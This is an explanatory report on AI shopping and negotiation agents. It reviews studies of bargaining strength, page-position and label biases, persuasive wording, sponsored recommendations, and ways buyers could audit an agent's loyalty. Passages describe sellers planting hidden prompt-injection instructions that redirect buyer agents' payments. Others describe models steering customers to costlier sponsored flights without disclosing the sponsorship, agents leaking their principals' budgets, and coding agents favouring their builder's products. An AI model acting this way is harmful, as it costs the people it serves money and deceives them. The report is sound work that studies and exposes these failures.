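Across the 161 items that sold in at least two of the markets, an agent running Opus, the stronger model, got $2.68 more than a Haiku agent when selling and paid $2.45 less when buying. Each difference is about a fifth of the median price of $12. People with Opus agents also completed about two more deals each. Their items were about 7 percentage points more likely to sell, but that difference could be due to chance.

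When an Opus agent sold to a Haiku agent, the average price was $24.18, compared with $18.63 when both agents ran on Opus. These averages don't control for which items were sold, so $2.45 is a better estimate of what a weak agent cost a buyer. The agents chose their own trades, so part of that $2.45 may come from Opus finding better opportunities rather than haggling better, but the person it represents benefits either way.

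Participants barely noticed the difference. They rated the fairness of each deal from 1 to 7, with 4 meaning fair to both sides, and the average was 4.05 for Opus agents' deals and 4.06 for Haiku agents' deals. Of the 28 people who had Haiku in one mixed market and Opus in the other, 17 ranked what Opus had bought and sold for them higher and 11 ranked Haiku's results higher. That split could be due to chance, but the sample was also too small to reveal a moderate preference. The fairness ratings are therefore stronger evidence that people on the losing side did not realise it.

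Instructions to bargain hard made no significant difference to prices. Sellers who asked for aggressive bargaining got about $6 more per item, but they had also set asking prices about $26 higher. After adjusting for asking prices, their advantage was too small to distinguish from chance. Buyers who asked for aggressive bargaining paid 56 cents more than other buyers, which could also be chance.

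The participants were volunteers trading with colleagues, and none had a business reason to exploit the others. Anthropic also sells access to both models, so it benefits if customers conclude that the larger one gets better deals. Random assignment of the models still makes the price differences credible, at least for these two models and this kind of market.

### When only the seller knows the cost

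Buyers usually know less than sellers. In *The Automated but Risky Game*, Zhu, Sun and colleagues (2025) tested nine AI models on purchases of electronics, vehicles and property. Both agents knew the retail price, but only the seller's agent knew the wholesale cost. The researchers used another AI model to estimate that cost.

Suppose a laptop retails for $1,000 and costs the shop $700. The buyer's agent has a budget of $1,200, $1,000, $850, $700 or $560, depending on the trial. It must get the lowest price it can without exceeding its budget, and the seller's agent must earn as much as it can without selling below $700. When the budget is $560, no price meets both limits, so both agents should walk away.

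OpenAI's o3 was the toughest bargainer as both buyer and seller, followed by GPT-4.1 and o4-mini. GPT-3.5, the oldest model, was the weakest. As a seller, however, o3 did not earn the most for its principal, because it kept prices high and lost many deals. GPT-4.1 combined good prices with more sales and earned about 13 times as much in total as GPT-3.5.

Zhu and colleagues also paired the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1, one of the stronger bargainers, with weaker models. The table shows the average discounts from the retail price, applied to a $1,000 product.

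| Buyer's agent | Seller's agent | Average discount | Price of a $1,000 product |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | DeepSeek-R1 | 6.1% | $939 |
| GPT-3.5 | DeepSeek-R1 | 3.0% | $970 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | GPT-3.5 | 17.4% | $826 |

The weak agent cost the buyer about $31 and the seller about $112. Sellers probably lost more because both sides knew the retail price. A buyer with a weak agent usually lost only a possible discount, whereas a seller could lose its whole margin. A second-hand bike has no such reference price, and in Anthropic's market a weak agent cost buyers almost as much as it cost sellers.

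Some agents also ignored their instructions. Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model from the Chinese company Alibaba, went over its budget in 11.8% of cases and GPT-3.5 in 6.3%. The other seven models stayed below 5%. Some buyers' agents paid more than the retail price when their budgets allowed it. This often happened after the seller's agent asked for the budget and the buyer's agent revealed it, despite instructions to keep it private unless necessary. Other agents kept asking for a lower price after the seller had named its minimum, until they ran out of turns.

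Average discounts were almost 9 percentage points smaller with the most generous budgets than with the tightest. Part of that gap came from the set-up, because any deal that stayed within a budget below the retail price had to include a discount. But agents with ample budgets also tended to accept the seller's price as soon as they could afford it. Someone who sets a high spending limit for convenience, as OpenAI expects its users to do eventually, could therefore pay more for the same product.

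Some of these results are out of date because newer models perform better. GPT-3.5 and Qwen2.5-7B made the worst errors, while the DeepSeek models, GPT-4.1, o3 and o4-mini never paid more than the retail price. Small models may remain common, though, particularly if people run agents on their phones to save money or protect their privacy. General progress also doesn't close the capability gap between buyers' and sellers' agents if sellers upgrade as fast as buyers.

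### Whether better instructions can make up for a weaker model

*Advancing AI Negotiations* (Vaccaro, Caoson and colleagues, 2025) reports a competition in which 253 people from more than 50 countries wrote instructions for negotiating agents. The agents all used the same model, GPT-4o-mini, but had different instructions. They held about 120,000 negotiations with one another over the price of a chair, the terms of a lease and a job offer.

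Friendly agents reached more deals than assertive ones but got less out of each. In the negotiations over leases and jobs, which involved several terms, friendly agents did better overall because fewer of their negotiations ended without a deal.

The entry with the best combined results was an agent that prepared before it spoke. It worked out its goals and walk-away price, considered what the other side might want, and compared several strategies. It reached a deal in 81% of its negotiations, and only 7% of agents captured more value for themselves. Opposing agents also rated it among the most pleasant to deal with.

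Differences between the studies may explain why these results seem to contradict Anthropic's finding that instructions made little difference. Anthropic's participants gave brief preferences in an interview, such as asking the agent to start low, whereas the competitors wrote complete strategies and had days to test them. The competition was also large enough to detect small effects. In Anthropic's market, an aggressive agent might have gained on some deals and lost others, leaving little overall difference. Opus may also have planned its bargaining well without being told to.

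If careful instructions do help, sellers have more reason to write them than buyers do. Suppose a week of testing improves an agent's results by $1 a deal. A shop that makes 10,000 sales a year gains $10,000, while a person who makes 100 purchases gains $100. The builder of a buyer's agent could do the same testing once for millions of users, but it would need a reason to get them lower prices. A builder that earns a percentage of each sale would earn slightly less if its users paid less.

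### Deals that leave both sides worse off

When two agents bargain over price alone, they can only move money from one side to the other, but negotiating other terms too can make both sides better off. Suppose a landlord would save $600 if a tenant signed a two-year lease instead of a one-year one, and the longer commitment would cost the tenant $200 in lost flexibility. If their agents agree on two years and reduce the total rent by $400, each side gains $200.

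*From Chats to Markets* (Liu, Gu and colleagues, 2026) tests this kind of bargaining with AgenticPay, a set of 160 tasks covering online shopping, food delivery, taxi rides and apartment rentals. Each agent has private preferences about several terms, such as delivery speed, returns or the length of a lease, and has to work out what the other side values.

The agents usually reached a deal, typically within three to seven rounds. But the deals captured only 57% to 67% of the value the two sides could have created together, depending on the model. Gemini 3.1 Pro scored highest, with 42.3 out of 100, followed by GPT-5.4 with 35.6 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 with 34.8.

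These scores make the agents look worse than they were. The formula rewards speed and an even division as well as total value. A first-round deal that captured 64% of the possible value and split it evenly would score about 53. If one side got three times as much as the other, the score would fall to about 45. Each model played both buyer and seller, so the results measure how much value two copies of a model wasted, not which model would beat another.

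How much value agents waste depends heavily on the task. *When LLM Agents Negotiate* (2026) tested nine models in supply-chain negotiations and found them only 4.6 percentage points short of the most efficient result. Almost two-thirds of that shortfall came from poor terms in otherwise sensible deals. The most capable models took the longest, averaging 3.25 rounds against 2.75 for the simplest, because they explored more proposals before settling.

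One reason for poor deals may be that agents don't act on what they know about the other side. *Counterparty Modeling is Not Strategy* (2026) found that agents could usually state what the other side wanted but did not reliably use that knowledge to trade one concession for another. Their opening offers had more influence on the result, as in the bike sale. Requiring agents to state what they would give and what they wanted in return made the offers clearer but did not improve the deals.

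### Agents that take the first offer

In AgenticPay, the average score fell from 36.4 with one buyer and one seller to 30.7 when more buyers or sellers took part, even though more sellers should help a buyer, whose agent can play them off against one another.

*Magentic Marketplace* (Bansal, Hua and colleagues, 2025) reports a similar problem in a simulated market that Microsoft built. Buyers' agents looked for restaurants and building contractors, messaged the businesses' agents, received offers and paid. A purchase counted as useful only if it met all of the customer's requirements. Suppose a customer wants a particular dish and outdoor seating, and values the meal at $22. The customer gains $12 if the agent pays $10 at a restaurant that offers both, but loses $10 if the restaurant has no outdoor seating.

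When the researchers gave the agents the three best-matching businesses, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash came close to the best possible result. The agents did worse when they had to search for themselves. As the list of search results grew from 3 businesses to 100, the customers' total gain fell by 4% with GPT-4o, 44% with GPT-5 and 65% with Claude Sonnet 4. The researchers had set GPT-5 to do very little reasoning, so it could probably do better than this result.

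Most of the models contacted only a few businesses, however many they found. They chose the first offer they received 60% to 100% of the time and rarely chose the third. Bansal and colleagues estimate that answering first gave a business a 10- to 30-fold advantage. These rates do not measure how much buyers lost, because taking the first offer is harmless when later ones are no better. But if agents behave this way in real markets, a business could gain more by answering a second sooner than by cutting its price.

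Results from 2026 suggest the problem persists. *Strategic Bargaining in Multi-Buyer Markets* (2026) describes frontier models that, when selling to several buyers, focus on the bids they already have instead of looking for better ones, and it uses extra training to correct this. A simpler remedy might work for many purchases. The builder could prevent a buyer's agent from paying until it has collected a certain number of offers.

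These experiments show that access to many offers helps a buyer only if the agent contacts the sellers, waits for their answers and compares them.

### How page position and labels change what agents buy

Most shopping agents choose among listings with fixed prices. To study those choices, Allouah, Besbes and colleagues built a mock online shop, described in *What Is Your AI Agent Buying?* (2025). Each page showed eight products in two rows of four. The researchers randomly changed the products' positions, prices, ratings, numbers of reviews and labels, then asked an agent to buy something suitable for a typical person. Randomizing the changes let them measure how each feature affected the agent's choices.

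The table shows how often an agent would choose a product after one change, if it would normally choose that product 10% of the time.

| Change to the listing | Claude Sonnet 4 | GPT-4.1 | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Sponsored" label | 8.9% | 8.0% | 7.9% |
| "Overall Pick" label from the shop | 24.3% | 19.9% | 42.6% |
| Rating 0.1 stars higher | 15.4% | 20.3% | 16.0% |

All three models were slightly less likely to buy a product with a "Sponsored" label. But companies usually buy advertising to get a better position, and for all three models a place in the top row raised the chance of a purchase by more than the label lowered it. Advertising could therefore still influence an agent that penalised every product it recognised as advertised.

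GPT-4.1 favoured products in the first column, Claude Sonnet 4 those in the middle two, and Gemini 2.5 Flash those in the two on the right. The researchers estimated that Claude would choose a given product about 4.5% of the time if it appeared in the bottom right corner and five times as often if it appeared in the middle of the top row. Telling the agents to ignore position barely reduced these effects. The effects also persisted when the agents received a plain text list instead of a web page.

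The "Overall Pick" label had a much larger effect than the "Sponsored" one. Allouah and colleagues converted it into money by estimating how much a seller with the label could raise its price without losing sales. In their statistical model, the label adds 1.06 to the appeal of a product for Claude, and a price increase subtracts 1.623 times the natural logarithm of the ratio between the new price and the old. The two cancel out when

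new price ÷ old price = *e*^(1.06 ÷ 1.623) ≈ 1.92.

If a $50 lamp gained the label, its price could therefore rise to $96 without making the lamp less appealing to Claude. With GPT-4.1, the price could rise by 65%, and with Gemini by 138%. Trusting the label may be reasonable if the shop awards it for quality. But a shop that awards it for other reasons could steer outside agents toward the products it prefers without paying the agents' builders.

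The models also made simple mistakes. When one of eight otherwise identical listings was slightly cheaper, GPT-4.1 failed to pick it about 9% of the time. Such errors were less common when the price difference was larger. Buyers who ask for the cheapest option are better protected, because the latest models in the study almost never broke explicit instructions about budget, colour or brand. Telling agents to prioritise price also made them less responsive to the "Overall Pick" label.

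### What a well-chosen sentence is worth

Sellers control their product descriptions, even if they can't always control where their products appear. Allouah and colleagues had a second AI model rewrite one product's description to appeal to buyers' agents, without inventing features. In three-quarters of the tests, the change had no significant effect. In the rest, the effect was often large, and the biggest gain was 23.6 percentage points of market share, for a phone cover. Some of the new descriptions may have helped buyers by making useful facts clearer. If every seller rewrote its descriptions, the gains would partly cancel out.

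Buecheler, Berbeglia and Guo (2026), in *A Cue's Hidden Price*, measured how much a single sentence affects which product a model chooses. They showed models two equally good products at the same price and added a sentence to one of them, such as a claim that more than 10,000 customers had chosen it. They then raised that product's price until the model picked it only half the time, and used the increase to measure the sentence's influence.

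When prices were equal, the models chose the product at least 95% of the time with each of six of the sentences and wordings. These six still differed in strength, because the price increase that cancelled their influence ranged from 1.6% to 21.4%, or from $3.20 to $42.80 on a $200 coffee machine.

A claim about popularity may contain real information, so an agent that pays a little more because of it isn't necessarily making a mistake. Paying more because of wording alone is more clearly a mistake. Buecheler and colleagues described one product with "9 out of 10 buyers keep it" and the other with "1 out of 10 buyers returns it." The return rate is the same in both, but agents paid one of the largest premiums in the study for the product with the positive wording.

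The effects depend on the setting as well as the model. When Buecheler and colleagues had agents choose between two matched products, a warning that only a few items were left made agents more likely to choose the product that carried it. When Allouah and colleagues gave agents a larger and more varied selection, similar warnings had little effect or a negative one. A seller therefore can't assume that a phrase that works on one agent will work on another.

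### False claims and hidden instructions

Sellers can also lie. In Bansal and colleagues' simulated market, some businesses claimed awards they had never won, invented customer reviews or spread false warnings about their competitors. Others hid instructions to the buyer's agent in their descriptions, a technique called prompt injection. The agent receives both the seller's description and the buyer's request as text, so it may mistake an instruction from the seller for one it should follow.

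Resistance to manipulation varied widely between models. Claude Sonnet 4.5 was almost unaffected by anything the researchers tried. GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash mostly resisted, although stronger hidden instructions sometimes worked on Gemini. With GPT-4o and two smaller open models, hidden instructions often redirected every payment to the dishonest business. The smaller models also responded to fake awards and false claims of popularity.

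Sellers' agents face similar attacks. In Vaccaro and colleagues' competition, the entry that captured the most value for itself tricked opposing agents into revealing their bargaining positions. Newer models may recognise some of these tricks. In a small AgenticPay test, agents running on GPT-5.4 refused offers to pay the full price that had extreme conditions hidden in the text, such as a 100-year right to refunds.

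An agent that resists manipulation can still shop badly. Claude Sonnet 4.5 resisted lies better than any other model in the simulated market, but in some tests it accepted the first offer every time.

### How far newer models have improved

In *PriceBench*, Kireyev (2026) had 28 models, including GPT-5.4, choose between pairs of real New York hotels at varying prices, showing each pair in both orders. Five small open models almost always picked the hotel shown first, whatever it offered. The other 23 responded to the hotels' features, though some still leaned toward one position.

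This suggests that the order of a short list no longer determines what capable models choose. Position may still matter on a crowded web page, where Allouah and colleagues found the strongest effects. Even in 2025, the effect varied by task. GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash clearly favored certain positions in the mock shop but hardly did so when choosing among three restaurants in Microsoft's market, perhaps because they could question the restaurants before paying.

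Updates can also change how an agent chooses without improving its choices. When Google replaced a preview of Gemini 2.5 Flash with the official release, the model switched from favoring the bottom row to favoring the top row. A seller that benefited from the old version could suddenly lose sales, and a user would have no reason to notice.

AgenticPay found large losses in deals with several terms, even with GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, and this is the strongest evidence of a remaining weakness. Companies have since released newer models, which may do better. None of these studies tested Muse, Dots or Instinct, whose builders can add rules, search tools and checks that a model on its own lacks.

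### Why a bad deal does not reveal its cause

Kireyev's results also show how much agents can differ even when no hotel pays a commission. Given the same choices, GPT-5.4 booked hotels at an average of $247 a night and Phi-4 Mini, a small Microsoft model, at $393. Among the models that chose most consistently, averages still ranged from $247 to $346. The models weighed price and quality differently when the request didn't say which mattered more.

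Models from the same company differed too. At a typical price of $250 a night, GPT-5.4 would pay $107 more for a hotel that guests rated one point higher out of ten. The smaller GPT-5.4 Mini would pay $222 more, and the smallest version, Nano, would pay $500 more. Studies of human travellers put the value of a point at no more than about $61, although they used different methods. The dollar amounts changed with the wording of the request, but the order of the models stayed broadly the same.

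A builder could therefore change what its users spend by switching to a cheaper model. OpenAI has already moved Dots to cheaper models. If the cheaper model gave more weight to ratings and less to price, users would book more expensive hotels, and it would look as if the hotels had begun to pay for recommendations.

Suppose again that an agent buys a coffee machine for $210 when another seller offers it for $200. Its builder may have steered it toward the seller that pays a higher commission. But the agent may also have missed the cheaper listing, favored the top row of the results, been swayed by a line about satisfied buyers, or accepted the first offer it received. The receipt is the same in each case, but the cause matters to the buyer because a better model would fix a lack of skill but could make an agent that favors its builder better at hiding it.

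Asking an agent why it made a choice might not help, since it can give a sensible reason when something else caused the choice. Anthropic could tell what a weaker agent cost only because it ran the same market four times with the same people and goods, while a shopper normally sees one deal.

A regular shopper could look for a pattern, but finding one would take many purchases. Suppose a weak agent overpays by $2.45 on average, as in Anthropic's market, and the difference from a good agent's price varies by about $10 from one purchase to the next. To have an 80% chance of detecting the loss, the buyer would need to compare about 130 purchases and know what a good agent would have paid for each. Even then, the buyer could not tell whether the agent was weak or disloyal without a test that changed only which seller paid the builder.

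This uncertainty also makes a dishonest builder harder to catch. When honest agents differ by almost $100 a night on the same hotel choices, an agent that adds $10 to favour a hotel that pays its builder still looks like one of the cheaper ones.

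## Do today's agents already favour those who pay their builders?

There is little public evidence that the shopping agents on sale in 2026 favour sellers who pay their builders. The evidence is mainly one extracted set of rules, a few small product studies and the builders' own statements, none of which separates payment from other reasons for preferring a seller. Controlled experiments provide stronger evidence that builders could influence what an agent recommends. Many AI models recommend a more expensive product when the company running them asks them to, and most people do not notice. But researchers set up those models, so the experiments don't show whether any builder has done this.

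### The rules inside Muse

Profound, a company that sells software for tracking how AI agents treat brands, says it extracted a file of shopping instructions from Meta's agent Muse on September 25, 2026. It gave the text to the trade publication State of Brand, which published an analysis on October 8. *Meta's shopping agent must fill its top 5 picks with well-known merchants* (Rijo, 2026) describes the instructions.

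Muse's first instruction is to save the shopper money. Muse then discards products that do not match the request, do not look high quality, or are priced far above or below the norm for their type. When ranking the rest, it strongly favours familiar sellers. The file describes filling the first five places with their products as "imperative" and repeats the preference twice elsewhere. Muse also favours brands and retailers that sell directly over resellers. On the open web, it looks at no more than three merchants' sites by default and returns at most ten products.

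These rules can conflict with the instruction to save money. If most coffee machines of a certain type cost $180 to $260 and a new shop sells a genuine one for $120, Muse might discard the offer because the price is abnormally low. Famous retailers also tend to have large advertising budgets, so a preference for them could help Meta's advertisers even if nobody at Meta intended it to.

Each rule has an innocent explanation. A price far below normal can signal a counterfeit or a scam, and an established shop is more likely to deliver and to accept a return. Checking three sites takes less computing power than checking thirty. Some models also tend to recommend famous brands without payment or instruction. Chu and Hou (2026), in *Incumbent Advantage*, asked three commercial models to recommend skincare products and found that they chose well-known brands every time when all the products had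 the same specifications. A rival's lead of less than 0.1 stars in ratings was enough to remove this preference.

None of the rules described above mentions who pays Meta. They also come from a single source with a commercial interest, because brands worried about their position in Muse are potential customers for Profound. State of Brand disclosed that interest, and Profound warned that the file might have changed since September.

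More importantly, the reporting does not explain how Muse picks the three stores, as Neely (2026) notes in *Meta Muse shortlist rules compress discovery*. A builder could steer buyers at that stage and still rank those stores' products honestly.

### Where Muse's suggestions come from

Profound also ran 50 shopping prompts through one Muse account. On a typical prompt, Meta's own product catalogue returned about 60 products from 30 merchants, while Muse's browser visited three sites and found four products at two merchants. Muse then showed the shopper six products, usually four from the browser and two from the catalogue. It therefore showed almost every product the browser found, but only about 1 in 30 of those from the catalogue.

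If Meta were pushing its own catalogue, one would expect a different pattern. Rijo reports that shoppers can buy inside the chat only when the product is in that catalogue, so Meta could probably charge a fee most easily on those sales. The convenience of paying in the chat may still draw buyers to the two catalogue products.

Profound calls the study small and exploratory, and all the prompts came from one retail category. The study also could not show whether Muse favours businesses that pay the fee on sales, because Meta had planned that fee but not yet introduced it. *Meta Muse partners with Shopify and gets blocked by Amazon* (Hutchinson, 2026) reports that Muse has no access to Amazon's products, so a missing offer would not necessarily be a sign of bias.

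### Other agents on sale

Amazon does not tell users of Alexa for Shopping how the agent weighs Amazon's products against alternatives, or whether profit margins and advertising relationships affect its recommendations. *Designing Loyalty*, a Stanford policy brief by Genasci Smith, Wu and King (2026), treats this as a structural conflict of interest. The agent could favour products that earn Amazon more without users knowing, but the lack of disclosure does not show that it does.

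Walmart's chief executive told investors in April 2026 that shoppers who used Sparky, the retailer's AI assistant, spent about 35% more than those who did not. Owens and Law (2026) cite this as a reason for concern in *An Old Fix for a New Kind of Salesman*. But people who open a shopping assistant may already intend to buy more, so the figure does not show that Sparky caused the extra spending. Sparky is also a seller's agent, and Walmart does not present it as neutral.

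Profound analysed 22.5 million shopping offers in ChatGPT and found that Walmart held the top purchase link more often than any other retailer. Walmart could have earned that position through low prices, wide stock or good product data. The analysis also found that the row of products changed with every request. A shop that falls from first place to third between two requests may therefore have moved by chance, so anyone testing ChatGPT for favouritism would have to repeat each request many times.

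Journalists have mostly tested whether the agents work. PYMNTS's *Meta's Muse Can't Order a Pizza Without Help* describes three errands that Muse struggled to complete. In a Bloomberg story carried by Fortune (2025), reporters asked several shopping bots what to buy their mothers for Christmas, and the most common answer was a bathrobe. Tests like these cannot show whether an agent favours sellers who pay its builder, because they do not vary which seller pays.

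The clearest evidence of agents favouring their own builders comes from programming. Free Systems' *The Quiet Bundling* describes tests in which coding agents chose whose AI service a new program should use. Anthropic's Claude chose Anthropic's software kit more than 80% of the time, and OpenAI's Codex chose OpenAI's almost every time. When the researchers told each agent that the rival's product was better, Codex mostly switched but Claude did not. The agents may choose their own builder's software because they know it best, but the builder still gains a paying customer.

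### Models asked to favour a sponsor

Researchers were studying advertisements in chatbot replies before companies began selling them. *Ads that Talk Back* (2024) reports that asking a model to include ads lowered its performance by only about 2% on some benchmarks. More recent experiments measure how much such requests harm the user.

*Ads in AI Chatbots?* (Wu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested 23 models as assistants on a flight-booking website. A customer wanted to fly from New York to Mumbai, and the model had to recommend one of two flights with similar schedules. One cost $500 to $699, and the other cost $1,200 to $1,500 and was run by an airline that sponsored the website. The researchers picked the sponsors at random for each trial and named them in the system prompt, which contains the operator's instructions and is not normally shown to users. One version of the prompt included an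 instruction to "try to guide customers towards" the sponsors' flights.

Of the 23 models, 18 recommended the sponsored flight more than half the time. In a second experiment, the customer asked for a flight on a particular airline that was not a sponsor. Most models brought up the sponsored flight anyway, and they often failed to disclose the sponsorship.

| Model | Recommended the more expensive sponsored flight | Did not disclose the sponsorship when bringing up a sponsored flight |
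|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 83% | 37% |
| Qwen 3 Next | 70% | 69% |
| GPT-5.1 | 50% | 89% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 37% | 70% |
| Claude 4.5 Opus | 28% | 98% |

Claude recommended the sponsored flight least often of these five models, but it was also the least likely to disclose the sponsorship when it mentioned a sponsored flight. The researchers neither required nor forbade disclosure in their instructions. They found no false statements about prices, flight times or stops, so a check for factual accuracy alone would have missed the problem.

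The models also recommended the sponsored flight more often to customers who seemed wealthy. They did so 64% of the time for customers with jobs such as neurosurgeon, and 49% of the time for customers with jobs such as warehouse worker. Nothing in the requests suggested that customers wanted to pay about $750 more for a similar flight, although rich travellers may care less about the price.

In a third experiment, people in financial trouble asked for advice, and the sponsors were two payday lenders, which make short-term loans at very high cost. The models had instructions to promote a sponsor only when they believed it necessary for the user's benefit. Claude 4.5 Opus suggested the lenders at most 1% of the time, while every other model Wu and colleagues tested did so at least 60% of the time.

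### Whether the models followed the money

In the main flight experiment, the models knew which airlines were sponsors but not how much the website would earn. Wu and colleagues therefore ran another version that stated the commission, set at 1%, 10% or 20% of the ticket price, and the customer's wealth. They described each model's choices with the equation

log-odds of recommending the sponsored flight = α − β × (extra cost ÷ customer's wealth) + γ × commission.

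Here α is the model's basic tendency to recommend the sponsor, β measures how much it responds to the customer's loss, and γ measures how much it responds to the company's gain.

Almost all the models had a moderate to high baseline tendency to recommend the sponsor. Most also responded to the customer's loss, but their response to the commission was inconsistent. Raising the commission on a $1,350 ticket from 1% to 20% increases it from $13.50 to $270, but this made little difference to many models. Some already recommended the sponsor so often that they had little room to do so more. Still, the results suggest that the request to favour sponsors mattered more than the size of the commission.

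The travel blog View from the Wing makes a related objection in *ChatGPT, Grok And Other AI Travel Agents Picked $1,500 Sponsored Flights*. It argues that the models were only following instructions, which is desirable for safety, and that the experiment is not evidence that ChatGPT or Gemini steers its users. It also points out that the cheapest flight is not always the best.

The blog is right that the experiment does not show how companies have instructed their own products. But obedience does not fully explain the results. When the researchers added an instruction to act only in the customer's interest, GPT-5.1 and GPT-5 Mini often recommended the sponsored flight more than 90% of the time. Claude 4.5 Opus, without extended reasoning, became much less likely to recommend it even when told to serve only the website. Airline quality is not a good explanation either, because the sponsored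 airlines were chosen at random and so were no better on average.

*Just Ask for a Table* (Maier, Sopa and colleagues, 2026) repeated the experiments with ten open models and two older OpenAI models. The open models recommended the sponsored flight 47% of the time on average, from 17% for a small Microsoft model to 81% for one of Alibaba's. GPT-4o did so 45% of the time, compared with the 71% that Maier and colleagues inferred from the original results. The rates may differ because OpenAI had updated the model.

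The exact percentages should be read with some caution. In an early run, Maier and colleagues measured a rate of 4.7% where the original results implied about 65%. The AI model classifying the answers had run out of space before giving its verdict, and their program counted the missing verdicts as unclear.

They also found that when the user first asked for a neutral comparison table, sponsored recommendations fell from 47% to 1% among the open models and from 53% to zero among OpenAI's. The models could compare the flights fairly, and a short request from the user outweighed the operator's hint. Such a request might not outweigh a firm order or a preference that a builder had trained into the model.

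### How many people notice

Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026), in *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, had 2,012 regular e-book readers choose a book they expected to receive. Some used an ordinary search page and others a chatbot running on one of five models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro. A random fifth of the books were "sponsored", so readers who ignored the promotion would pick one about 20% of the time.

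| How the system promoted sponsored books | People who chose one | Accuracy in spotting promoted books |
|---|---|---|
| Search page listed them first | 22.4% | 2.9% |
| Chatbot listed them first but described all books neutrally | 26.8% | 3.6% |
| Chatbot tried to persuade | 61.2% | 17.9% |
| Chatbot tried to persuade, with a warning and "Sponsored" labels | 55.5% | 35.1% |
| Chatbot tried to persuade while hiding its intent | 40.7% | 9.5% |

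The accuracy figure is the share of books people named as promoted that really were sponsored, counting anyone who noticed no bias as zero.

Putting sponsored books first made little difference, but persuasion more than doubled the share of people who chose a sponsored book. The warning and labels helped people identify these books but did not reduce how often people chose them by a statistically significant amount. The five models did not differ significantly from one another, unlike those in the flight experiments. Salvi and colleagues explicitly told their chatbots to persuade people, whereas Wu and colleagues had only encouraged their models to favour sponsors.

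The chatbots rarely invented facts. They praised the sponsored books and added caveats to the others or described them in a few flat words. Conversations with more of these lukewarm descriptions were more likely to end in a sponsored choice, but the researchers did not vary the tactics separately, so they could not prove that the tactics caused those choices.

The experiment measured influence better than harm. The sponsored books were chosen at random, so they were no worse than the others on average, and participants didn't spend their own money. Participants could swap their book for $1, and those a chatbot had persuaded were about as likely to keep theirs as everyone else. After the researchers revealed the promotion, the share who kept their book fell by about 5 percentage points in the groups that had faced persuasion.

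Only 22% of people in the open persuasion group reported any bias, and 15% did when the chatbot hid its intent. In the earlier coffee-machine example, steering one purchase earned the builder an extra $17. If 15% of buyers noticed and left, the builder would lose about $9 in expected future income per steered purchase with users worth $60 each, or $45 with users worth $300 each. Steering would therefore be profitable only in the first case. The true losses would probably be smaller, because the researchers asked people directly about bias and some users who notice it would stay.

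People who delegate a purchase may notice even less. A chatbot has to persuade the buyer, which leaves clues in the conversation, whereas an agent can present a single product for approval. The book experiment did not test agents that do this.

### What builders promise

OpenAI places advertisements below ChatGPT's answers, and its head of advertising sales describes the company's principles as "answer independence, privacy, and user control", according to the marketing company Goodie. If OpenAI follows these principles, it cannot give ChatGPT the kind of instruction that Wu and colleagues used on behalf of an advertiser.

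A promise about advertisements and answers does not settle how an agent such as a Dot should choose which shops to search, which offers to discard and where to buy when several shops sell the same product. OpenAI's earlier promise about Instant Checkout covered product rankings, but its ranking rule still favoured the merchants that paid the fee. ChatGPT Wallet avoids that conflict of interest as long as it charges no commission.

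Meta's promise to keep Muse conversations out of its advertising systems concerns privacy, so Meta could still rank businesses that pay the planned fee above those that do not. Instinct rejects advertising, but it could still favour shops that pay it commissions. To cover purchases fully, a builder would have to promise that no payment of any kind will influence any stage, including the choice of which shops to search.

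### From willing models to disloyal products

The experiments show that one sentence in an operator's instructions can make many models recommend a much worse deal, often without disclosing the sponsorship. Other researchers have reproduced the main result. A builder could therefore steer buyers today with very little technical work. The Muse file neither shows that Meta does this nor rules it out.

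None of these studies tested whether Muse, a Dot, Instinct or Alexa for Shopping changes its choice when the only difference between two sellers is what they pay the builder. The experiments relied on written instructions, so they do not show what would happen if a builder trained a model to earn more revenue. Most of the models date from 2025 or earlier, and the results varied too much between models to predict how their successors would behave. None of the experiments followed an agent through a real purchase with the buyer's own money.

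## Can the buyer check whose side the agent is on?

A buyer acting alone can rarely tell whether an agent is loyal, because one purchase shows neither the offers the agent rejected nor what a loyal agent would have bought. Organisations that pool data from many purchases can judge loyalty much better. The most convincing evidence would come from a paired test: giving an agent two requests that differ only in which seller pays its builder, then comparing its choices.

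### Why one purchase reveals little

A buyer who finds the $210 coffee machine elsewhere for $200 still cannot tell whether the agent was careless or deliberately steered them to the higher price. Few buyers would look for a lower price, and people with the weaker agent in Anthropic's office market did not notice that they were getting worse deals.

A pattern can emerge over many purchases. An investigator could take purchases made by a suspect agent and similar ones made by a loyal agent, and record how far each price was above or below the usual price for that product. Suppose steering costs buyers $10 on average and these gaps have a standard deviation of $40, so about two-thirds of them lie within $40 of the average. The investigator then needs about

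16 × 40² ÷ 10² = 256

purchases in each group. The 16 reflects two conventional choices: an 80% chance of detecting a real loss, and a 5% chance of a false alarm when there is no loss.

| Average loss per purchase | Purchases needed in each group | Time for a household making 50 purchases a year |
|---|---|---|
| $10 | 256 | 10 years |
| $5 | 1,024 | 41 years |
| $1 | 25,600 | 1,024 years |

The household would also have to make half of these purchases through an agent it already knew was loyal. A consumer organisation with 512 volunteers could collect enough purchases for the $10 case in one day.

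A builder that steered purchases only occasionally would be much harder to catch. If an agent overspends by $10 on one purchase in ten, the average loss is $1, and even a large organisation would struggle to collect the 51,200 purchases needed to detect it. The organisation would do better to concentrate on rare purchases such as travel insurance, where steering pays the builder most.

### Paired tests and mystery shopping

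Paired tests need far fewer purchases because they remove most of the variation between products. An auditor could request the same coffee machine twice, at the same time and from similar accounts, changing only which seller pays commission. If the difference between the two prices paid has a standard deviation of $20, about 32 pairs (8 × 20² ÷ 10²) are enough to detect an average loss of $10.

A consistent difference would show that payment changed the agent's choices, even if the auditor knew nothing about how the agent worked. But the result would apply only to the products, accounts and dates tested. If the auditor found no difference, there could still be an effect too small for the test to detect.

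Buecheler and colleagues, who measured how much one sentence in a product description sways an agent, show how to run such tests on a large scale. In 113,472 trials, they put the sentence on each of two matched products equally often and showed the product that carried it first exactly half the time. This balance matters because some agents favour whatever they see first. But an agent that always took the first listing would then choose each product half the time and appear indifferent, so an auditor also has to examine the results separately for each order.

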